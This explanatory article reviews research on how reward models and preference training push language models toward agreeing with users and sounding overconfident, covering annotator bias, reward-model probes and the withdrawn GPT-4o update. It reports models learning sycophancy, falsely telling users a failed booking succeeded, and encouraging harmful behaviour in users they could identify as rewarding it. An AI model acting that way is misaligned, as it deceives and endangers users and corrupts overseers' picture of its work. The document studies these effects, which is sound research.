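Collecting more labels measures a systematic tilt more precisely but doesn't change its size. Random flips, however, shrink the gap. If annotators in the hedging example click the wrong button on a random 20% of pairs, the plain answers' win rate falls from 55% to 53%, and the gap from 0.20 to 0.12. Every other win rate also moves towards 50%, but none crosses it, so the order of the answers stays the same. For its own method of learning from comparisons, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that independent flips at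 rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, or 0.6 here, without changing its direction. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the expected trend in reward learning persisted even when noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* also covers annotators who sometimes pick whichever answer comes first. This habit adds a term that depends only on the order of the answers, so developers can cancel it by shuffling them. Shuffling can't remove the effect of a dislike of hedges, because the hedge is part of the answer.

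A tilt can affect the model even if only some annotators share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that stressful working conditions change what annotators reward. They have not measured this, and their figures are hypothetical. If a fifth of the labels come from people whose preference for some kind of answer has risen by 15 percentage points, the overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 11. Shared working conditions can also make annotators' labels less independent, which makes the tilt harder to measure but does not reduce it. In one illustration, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones would.

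Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, introduced a tilt into preference labels to see how it would affect the trained model. They signed the answers in a public dataset with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and had 60 simulated annotators vote on them. On average, the annotators favoured women's names and names associated with Black people by about 1 in log-odds, which means a favoured name would win about 73% of the time between otherwise equal answers. Before DPO, the models signed with each group's names about equally often. Afterwards, the two main models put between 96% and 99% of the probability on the favoured names. They reached 99% on race even though 20 of the 60 annotators belonged to a group that leaned the other way.

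Ferrara and colleagues also prove that developers can't work out from votes alone how much all annotators favour a feature in common, because a shared bias and a real difference in quality produce exactly the same votes. Developers can work out only how much more one annotator favours the feature than another does, and only if they know who cast each vote and the annotators' comparisons overlap enough. They could therefore never settle whether a 55% win rate for plain answers is unfair to hedged ones by collecting more votes of the same kind. They would need outside evidence, such as Hosking and colleagues' own check for errors.

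### Measuring the gap for agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models have such gaps in favor of agreeing with users' mistakes. They used questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar collections, in versions that put pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first reply by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

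On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave answers that agreed with the mistake a higher average score than answers that corrected it. This happened slightly more often with challenges to a first reply than with suggested answers. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest, at about 7 billion parameters, was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model answer them freely, and applied best-of-N. Larger values of N produced more agreement with the user's mistake where the gap favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. This is partly built into the design, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But the second model had no instructions to agree or correct, so the result still shows that gaps measured on staged answers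 carry over to ordinary ones. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistakes more often than the version from before that training. That fits the theory, although the researchers compared two existing models and did not train one against the gaps they had measured.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the theorem. Companies often use much larger reward models than the ones tested. At least one prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, contains no false belief. The model also wrote the agreeing answers under instructions not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more assured. Shapira and colleagues accept that part of the gap may come from a preference for assertive wording or fewer hedges. Such a preference would itself be a finding about confidence, but the experiment can't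 separate it from a preference for agreement.

### When the tilt does not grow

The change in a feature's share depends on s × (1 − s), so training has little effect on a feature that almost never varies in the starting model's answers. If "definitely" appears in one answer in 10,000 and has a reward advantage of 0.20, it ends up in only about 0.55% of answers even at k = 20. Shapira and colleagues point out that knowledge limits the growth of agreement in the same way, because a model that is sure of the facts whatever the user suggests rarely produces an agreeing answer for training to reinforce. But a lopsided start can also do harm. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which training a model that starts out leaning 99 to 1 can eliminate the minority answer, even when the reward model's own preferences are more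 even.

Rare, extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the tilt. Suppose one in twenty hedged answers scores 3 and the rest score 0, while every plain answer scores 1. Plain answers have the higher average, and at k = 1 the hedged share falls from 30% to 24%. At k = 2 it rises to 55% instead, because the exponential weights grow fastest for the few answers that score 3.

The reversal can also reduce hedging. In the medical example, the average gap slightly favoured hedged answers because a few plain ones were dangerous. Hedging starts at a 30% share and rises under very weak pressure, but the direction changes at about k = 0.1. By k = 5, training has removed the dangerous plain answers, promoted the other plain ones, and cut hedging to 6%. Strong optimisation can therefore make a model hedge less even when the average reward gap favours hedging.

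The Bradley-Terry model can't fit some preferences. It assumes that log-odds add up, so that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C, but real choices may not follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers in which the bias statistic is clearly positive (0.32) but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap keeps the right sign if the tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For a tilt of 0.20, with every preference between 10% and 90%, the guarantee holds only if that error is below 1.8 percentage points. A reward model's error could easily be larger, so for small tilts such as the one against hedges, the sign has to be measured on the reward model itself.

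Evidence from real annotators is mixed too. In a dataset with 227 annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found nearly identical tilts towards longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting (0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds). DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, but raised its use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between runs. A tilt in the labels therefore did not reliably predict the change in the model. One possible reason is that formatted answers tend to be longer, in which case the two tilts partly measure the same preference.

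Preference training does not always push a model towards agreement. Papadatos and Freedman, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), found that the reward model Starling-RM did not increase a model's tendency to praise poems that users said they liked. Starling-RM was trained on synthetic data, so the result is limited evidence about human labels.

### People who label answers to their own prompts

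Annotators may favour agreement out of politeness to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared belief is a major cause, the tilt should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models trained on labels collected this way are more sycophantic than those trained on labels from independent annotators, but they did not test this.

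*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers suggestive evidence. Participants considered hypothetical conflicts between people and rated the quality of agreeing answers 0.63 points higher than a baseline of 4.87. A proper test would compare their ratings with outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the users in the conversation, who were simulated by language models. On political questions, the trained model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user expressed. In another task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings to a model that admitted it, so the model learned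 to claim that the booking had gone through. Hedging can lower a model's reward much as admitting the error did here.

In their simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It identified those users from cues in their background information and behaved normally with everyone else. In the calculations above, the majority dilutes a minority's tilt. There is much less dilution when a model can recognise the minority, so having more careful raters than careless ones may not be enough to prevent a tilt in the model.

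### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

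OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

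Hypothetical numbers show how that could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the primary signal favours correcting users by 0.2, and thumbs ratings favour agreeing with them by 0.5. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 20%, the combined signal favours correction by 0.06. A moderate change in the weights, to 60% and 40%, makes it favour agreement by 0.08, and optimisation then pushes the model towards agreeing with users. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or gaps.

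The episode also fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, since ChatGPT users do that. But it can't confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. OpenAI was also writing about agreement and flattery, so the case is only indirect evidence about hedging.

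Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions. Its trials rely on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial had much the same tilt as the signal that had helped train the model.

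## What reward models pay for confidence

Whether training makes a model more or less confident depends on the scores its reward model gives. Researchers can easily test this by scoring two versions of the same answer that differ only in the words or number that convey confidence, and seeing which scores higher.

### An early probe

Zhou and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It was trained on the four preference datasets they had searched for hedges. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored 30 common openings, such as "I think it's".

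| Opening | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.9-point gap means a plain opening should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than annotators showed in the datasets. The reward model also scored strengtheners 3.2 points below plain openings, although people in the Marvin game relied on the two about equally.

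The direction of these gaps is more believable than their size. The openings broke off before naming a city, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike anything in ordinary preference data. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is close to a refusal when nothing follows it, so a hedged answer that names the capital may not score as low.

### The same answer with a different number

Leng and colleagues took almost 3,000 pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a public benchmark with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer to each prompt, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of the answers. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. Before the prompt, they placed an instruction to rate from 0 to 10 how certain the model was that its answer was accurate or helpful.

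They ran four comparisons:

- **Original answers.** Chosen against rejected, with no scores or added instruction. This measures how well the reward model recognises the better answer.
- **Confidence reversed.** The chosen answer with a low score against the rejected answer with a high one. This tests whether stated confidence can outweigh quality.
- **Chosen answer twice.** The same good answer with a high score and with a low one. Preferring the high score is reasonable here.
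- **Rejected answer twice.** The same bad answer with a high score and with a low one. A reward model that matched confidence to quality would prefer the low score.

The table gives results for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probability ratios serve as rewards. The percentages exclude pairs in which neither version won.

| Comparison | Preference counted | ArmoRM | ArmoRM, no instruction | Tulu 2 DPO | Tulu 2 DPO, no instruction |
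| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | Rejected answer | 8% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| Confidence reversed | Rejected answer | 59% | 11% | 36% | 31% |
| Chosen answer twice | High score | 97% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| Rejected answer twice | High score | 87% | 53% | 59% | 62% |

With the instruction in place, changing one confidence score raised the rate at which ArmoRM picked the worse answer from 8% to 59%. ArmoRM favoured high confidence scores slightly less on rejected answers than on chosen ones, so answer quality had some influence. Tulu 2 DPO had a weaker preference for high scores, but it was almost the same for chosen and rejected answers.

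Leng and colleagues ran the same tests on 15 models. With the instruction, every model usually preferred high scores on rejected answers, from 55% of the time for UltraRM-13b to 94% for two of the Llama-based models. In the reversed comparison, ten of the 15 preferred the worse answer more often than not.

The instruction matters a great deal. When the researchers removed it and left only the score, none of the 15 reward models picked the worse answer most of the time. The median preference for high scores on rejected answers fell from 83% to 63%, and two models, UltraRM-13b and stablelm-2-12b-chat, switched to preferring low scores. One plausible reason is that the instruction defines the score as a rating of accuracy or helpfulness, so "Confidence: 2" effectively labels the answer as poor. Marking down an answer with that label is not obviously a mistake.

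A rejected answer isn't always wrong. Leng and colleagues give the example of a rejected answer on how to detail a car, which sensibly recommends washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming. High confidence in that answer wouldn't be a serious error. Recognising this problem, they filtered some of the datasets used to train their own correction, removing pairs whose answers were too close in quality.

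Win counts also don't measure the size of a preference. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even a small gap can decide every comparison. If it had learned the 0.2-point gap from the earlier hedging example, where annotators preferred the plain version 55% of the time, the plain version would win every comparison between otherwise identical answers. A count of 97% therefore doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated what it learned. To measure how much weight the reward model gives confidence, researchers have to test it against another quality that raises the score, as the reversed comparison does.

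### A right answer with a hedge against a wrong one without

The most informative test of hedging compares its effect on reward scores with the effect of correctness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers from school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Each answer had two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

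For a reward model that is capable of the task, they set out an ideal ordering:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and incorrect ≥ direct and incorrect

The last step gives a model a reason to hedge. Let a be the reward a correct answer loses by hedging, and b the reward an incorrect answer gains. If a model has probability p of being right, hedging raises its expected reward when

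(1 − p) × b > p × a, or p < b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the model does best by hedging whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If b is negative, hedging lowers the reward even on wrong answers, so the model does best by never hedging, however unsure it is.

All five reward models usually scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one, so b was mostly negative. The first two result columns below are simple averages over the four question sets.

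| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

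Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer contained the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B topped the leaderboard for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, when Fein and colleagues wrote. Even so, on the mathematics questions it preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. In the Kazakhstan example, such a penalty could lead a reward model to score "It's Almaty" above "I'm not sure, but I think it's Astana", even if it would otherwise get the capital right.

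The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had probed, showed the smallest penalty of the five with complete answers. This is another reason to doubt the size of the gaps measured on unfinished openings. But its accuracy could not fall much, since it was close to guessing on these questions even without hedges.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong options. It preferred the hedged version of wrong answers 62.6% of the time. It preferred the direct form of the correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. Its preference for directness therefore varied with the accuracy of its ranking, roughly as it would under the ideal ordering. On the mathematics questions, the same model preferred the direct form more than 99% of the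 time whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. A reward model can thus score hedging appropriately without special correction, but this one did so in only one of four subjects.

Fein and colleagues also added a confidence label of "low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and checked which one the reward model scored best. They avoided numbers because some models favoured particular ones. They then measured the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model could pick out the correct answer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Skywork-Llama-8B did best at 0.35, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored 0.18, and the OpenAssistant model scored zero. Skywork-Llama-8B also had the second-largest penalty for hedging, so a good result with explicit labels is poor evidence of how a reward model treats doubt expressed in a sentence.

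The hedging test used only one hedge, a fairly strong one, and readers respond very differently to "I believe" and "I'm not sure". The hedged version was also seven words longer, and these reward models are sensitive to length. In a separate mathematics test, the OpenAssistant model scored much better when the researchers padded the correct answers, while the newer models scored worse. That padding added about 300 words, far more than the hedge did, but length could still account for a little of the penalty in the newer models and hide a little of it in the OpenAssistant model. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would have ruled this out.

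### Where the penalty comes from

Reward models may learn the penalty partly from annotators who dislike doubt. The counts in the preference data support this explanation, as does the rough match between the order of the OpenAssistant scores and the order of annotators' choices. But it can't fully explain Leng and colleagues' results, because preference datasets generally contain no appended confidence scores. The models' preference for "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2" must have carried over from something else, such as a preference for confident wording, or from what the underlying language model had already learned about ratings.

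That second possibility deserves more attention because developers build reward models from language models, and some of the original tendencies survive. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, the open model families from Meta and Google. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the original language models' probabilities. It also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models also slightly favour text written by their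 own base model, whatever their preference data.

Neither result concerns hedging, but Fein and colleagues' five models allow a rough comparison of base and training. The three Skywork models share a training process but have different bases. The Llama and Qwen versions of similar size lost similar amounts to hedging, 27.1 and 23.1 points. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B share a Llama base but were trained differently, and they preferred the hedged wrong answer 5% and 26% of the time. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as the base for hedging. The results for confidence labels fit inheritance better, since the two Llama-based models had the highest correlations. Five models are far too few to settle either point. Zhou and colleagues also found that before RLHF, language models hedged more often than they expressed certainty. This counts against the simplest form of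 inheritance, in which a reward model favours the wording its base uses most.

The lower accuracy of hedged answers could also produce the penalty, even if annotators don't dislike doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when models hedged without being asked to, their hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. These rates allow a rough estimate of the penalty. Suppose an annotator ignores tone, picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. If errors in the two answers were independent, she would choose the unhedged answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.49. That is more than twice the gap in the earlier hypothetical example, even though this annotator has no bias. The real gap would probably be smaller, since both answers to a hard question are likely to be wrong.

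Treating a hedge as a sign of error is reasonable when a reward model can't otherwise distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It is a weak sign, though, because three-quarters of the wrong answers in that study contained no hedge. It should also count for less when the reward model can assess correctness directly. If the penalty for hedging comes from this inference, it should shrink in points as the score gap between the correct and incorrect plain answers grows. Win rates can't show whether it does, but the underlying scores could.

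These explanations are compatible, and a reward model may also amplify any bias it learns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a way to check for this. It measured how strongly several features correlated with being preferred in the training labels, then changed one feature of the answers at a time and collected judgments of the altered pairs from both people and reward models. If changing a feature alone barely affects people's judgments but strongly affects the reward model's, the reward model has exaggerated that feature's importance.

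### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would need to control both the hedges and the labels. They could start with questions that have known answers, write a hedged and a direct version of each answer, and build three training sets from those versions.

| Training set | Where hedges appear | What the labels reward | What a penalty would point to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
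| Neutral | Equally often on right and wrong answers | Accuracy only | The base model |
| Informative hedges | More often on wrong answers | Accuracy only | Inference from lower accuracy |
| Biased labels | Equally often on right and wrong answers | Accuracy, with a small tilt against hedges | Annotators' dislike of doubt |

Researchers would then train reward models on each set from at least two base models, with identical settings and several amounts of data, as Christian and colleagues did for values. They would score hedged and direct versions of new answers and report the average gap in points. The test should include mild hedges, strong hedges, and neutral openings of the same length.

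If a penalty appeared after training on the neutral set, differed between base models and persisted as the data grew, that would be strong evidence that the reward model inherited it from its base model. Any additional penalty from the other two sets would show how much inference and biased labels contribute. Researchers could also use the biased set to detect exaggeration, because they would know exactly how much bias they had added. A gap much larger than that bias implies would have to come from the reward model. People could also judge the same test pairs. If they preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer and a reward model trained on ordinary human labels preferred the direct one, a simple dislike of doubt among annotators could not explain the difference.

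## What happens to stated confidence in training

If reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, language models trained with them should express less of it. Researchers have tested this directly since 2022 by comparing the same model before and after preference training, and the trained model usually sounds more confident. Annotators' contribution to this change is much harder to measure, because models can be badly overconfident even before preference training.

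### Early comparisons

The best-known comparison is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The charts cover multiple-choice questions, and "confidence" is the probability the model gives to the letter A, B, C or D. These probabilities matched accuracy well before reinforcement learning and clearly less well afterwards.

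Kalai and colleagues explain why a model should be calibrated just after pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to real text. If the model puts too much probability on everything it considers likely, lowering those probabilities slightly and raising the rest would improve its predictions, so further pretraining should remove the error. Reinforcement learning optimizes for reward instead, and that objective does not correct probabilities for being too high.

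The GPT-4 charts show internal confidence, and the damage in them doesn't carry over directly to the confidence a model states. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether models can judge their own answers. They used the probabilities a model gives to its answer being true and to its knowing the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as a qualified yes. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked RLHF-trained models to state their confidence and found that the stated figures could be better calibrated than the token probabilities. The figures were still too high under simple prompts, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

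In 2023, Zhou and colleagues studied how models express confidence in words rather than numbers. They tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 49 prompts and collecting 125,244 answers. Given only the question, the models almost never indicated how sure they were. Most of the other prompts asked them to, and across those prompts 20% of answers contained strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and 14% contained hedges (expressions of uncertainty). Of the answers with strengtheners, 47% were wrong. Guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the strengtheners carried some information, but not enough for a reader to rely on them.

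The researchers then compared stages of training and found that in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning both used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF used more strengtheners. LLaMA-2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had gone through both supervised training and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effects of the two.

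This reversal is consistent with the preference data, even though annotators there chose plain answers over strengthened ones. Most of these prompts required a marker, which ruled out the plain statements annotators like best, and annotators preferred strengtheners to hedges. A model trained on these labels should therefore use strengtheners when a prompt requires a marker and plain statements when it doesn't, and the models did both.

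### The same model before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues first compared stated confidence in two public pairs of models: a supervised version of Llama 3 8B and its RLHF successor, and Tulu 2 7B and its DPO successor. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The RLHF and DPO versions gave mostly high ratings, while the earlier versions' ratings were more spread out.

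They then trained models themselves. Starting from supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on 20,480 prompts with an ordinary reward model. They tested the results on six question sets:

- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- SciQ, science exam questions
- CommonsenseQA, which needs everyday knowledge
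- TruthfulQA, built around common misconceptions
- Object Counting, which asks how many things a text mentions
- Professional Knowledge, from MMLU's accounting, law, medicine and teaching questions

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answers without writing out its reasoning. AUC, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

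| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Estimated average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 12% → 11% | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 98.3% → 99.4% |
| SciQ | 87% → 91% | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72% → 76% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41% → 47% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 87.3% → 89.0% |
| Object Counting | 48% → 49% | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 98.8% → 99.9% |
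| Professional Knowledge | 48% → 50% | 0.43 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 91.1% → 91.2% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of 23 comparisons and rose in the other 10. The comparisons covered both models, with and without written reasoning. AUC fell in 14, mostly by very little, and accuracy rose in 20.

ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. If the model is underconfident in some bins, the sum is a little too high. By this estimate, stated confidence rose in all 23 comparisons, but only by about one percentage point on average, from roughly 95% to 96%. ECE fell where accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

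The direction of the change is therefore consistent, but most of the overconfidence was present before preference training. At that stage, Llama 3 8B got 12% of the GSM8K questions right when answering directly, with a stated confidence of about 98%.

The DPO results are similar. ECE fell in 16 of 24 comparisons, while estimated confidence rose in 20. The largest rise, about three points, was for Llama 3 8B answering directly.

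A control PPO run gives more evidence about the cause. In the ordinary run, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had little chance to reward a high one. In the control, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask, and the reward model was the same. Llama 3 8B's estimated confidence when answering directly rose to 99.7%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary RLHF and 94.1% before it. On GSM8K and Object Counting, it gave the top rating almost every time. Mistral 7B's confidence rose much less, from 95.8% to 96.5%, perhaps because its training used a lower learning rate and a KL penalty five times as large.

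This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for high numbers carries over to the model trained with it. It is weaker evidence about annotators, since the reward model probably didn't learn that preference directly from their labels.

### How much blame annotators deserve

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF necessarily produces systems that assert things whether or not they have grounds to, because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty. In one example, a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

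The essay offers no new data, and it overstates its case by claiming that truth has no effect on the reward. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked answers down slightly for factual mistakes, and reward models usually prefer the better answer when tone is equal. Several other explanations fit the Tokyo example equally well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists annotators' preference for confident answers as one of several causes, along with grading that rewards guessing and fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities.

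Distinguishing three kinds of overconfidence makes these causes easier to separate. A model may assign extreme token probabilities, guess when it should say "I don't know", or word its answers too confidently and give them confidence ratings that are too high. A cause of one kind may be unrelated to the others.

### Sharpening

Optimisation can make a model more certain even if annotators don't care about tone. Under the ideal training described earlier, a 60% majority for one answer can become a 98% probability of giving it. That alone would produce the pattern in the GPT-4 charts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar account by Xie and colleagues, in which supervised training tends towards calibrated confidence while reward optimisation leads to overconfidence. The reward optimisation methods they include are PPO, DPO and GRPO, an algorithm common in reasoning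 training.

Sharpening should exaggerate a model's existing tendencies. Leng and colleagues' results fit this, since their supervised models already gave very high ratings and reinforcement learning pushed those ratings slightly higher. The GPT-3 series does not fit, because its supervised version hedged more often than it used strengtheners, and sharpening alone should have increased the hedging. A reward that favors confident wording better explains the reversal.

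The two causes also need different fixes. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can undo a uniform sharpening, but it won't restore "I'm not sure" in a model that has stopped writing it.

A cleaner test would use preference data in which every answer appears in a hedged and a plain version, and the two versions win equally often among answers of the same quality. Training on these labels should still make token probabilities more extreme. If the model also hedged less after training, annotators' dislike of doubt could not be the reason.

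### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is only 30% sure that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana. Answering "Astana" scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the model were only 3% sure. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever a model believes about the answer.

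"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

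p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so the model with 30% confidence should decline.

Training experiments confirm that models abstain more often when they are rewarded for it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with full credit for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. The original model rarely abstained, but after this training it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining questions at random would have left that figure about the same, so the model had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less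 than 15% in relative terms.

A large reward for abstaining is risky, because a model trained only to maximize that reward would do best by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward and found that moderate values could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

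None of this shows that grading caused the original habit, since a new reward could also override a habit that came from annotators. Benchmarks normally measure finished models, so they affect training mainly through developers' decisions about which methods and versions to keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that this pressure is strong, but they don't measure it.

Another limit of the argument is that it explains why a model guesses but not why it states its guesses without hedging. A grader that looks only for the name of the city gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's Astana" the same point as "It's Astana". A model shaped only by tests should therefore answer nearly every question but still hedge the answers that are guesses. Annotators, however, mark down hedges as well as refusals. If developers changed the tests but kept the annotators' labels, and models began to abstain but still didn't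 hedge, both explanations would be partly right.

### Imitation of confident text

A model can also learn overconfidence by copying. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a language model picks up the way people sound when they are sure, but not how often they are right. In supervised training, even flawless examples could cause overconfidence. A person who writes an example answer about the capital of Kazakhstan either knows it or looks it up, and has no reason to hedge. The model copies the unhedged style and then uses it for questions it can't answer.

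The best evidence that high stated confidence comes from imitation is that Llama 3 8B stated 98% confidence on GSM8K before preference training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This also fits imitation, but preference training could explain it too, because instruction-tuned models have often had it.

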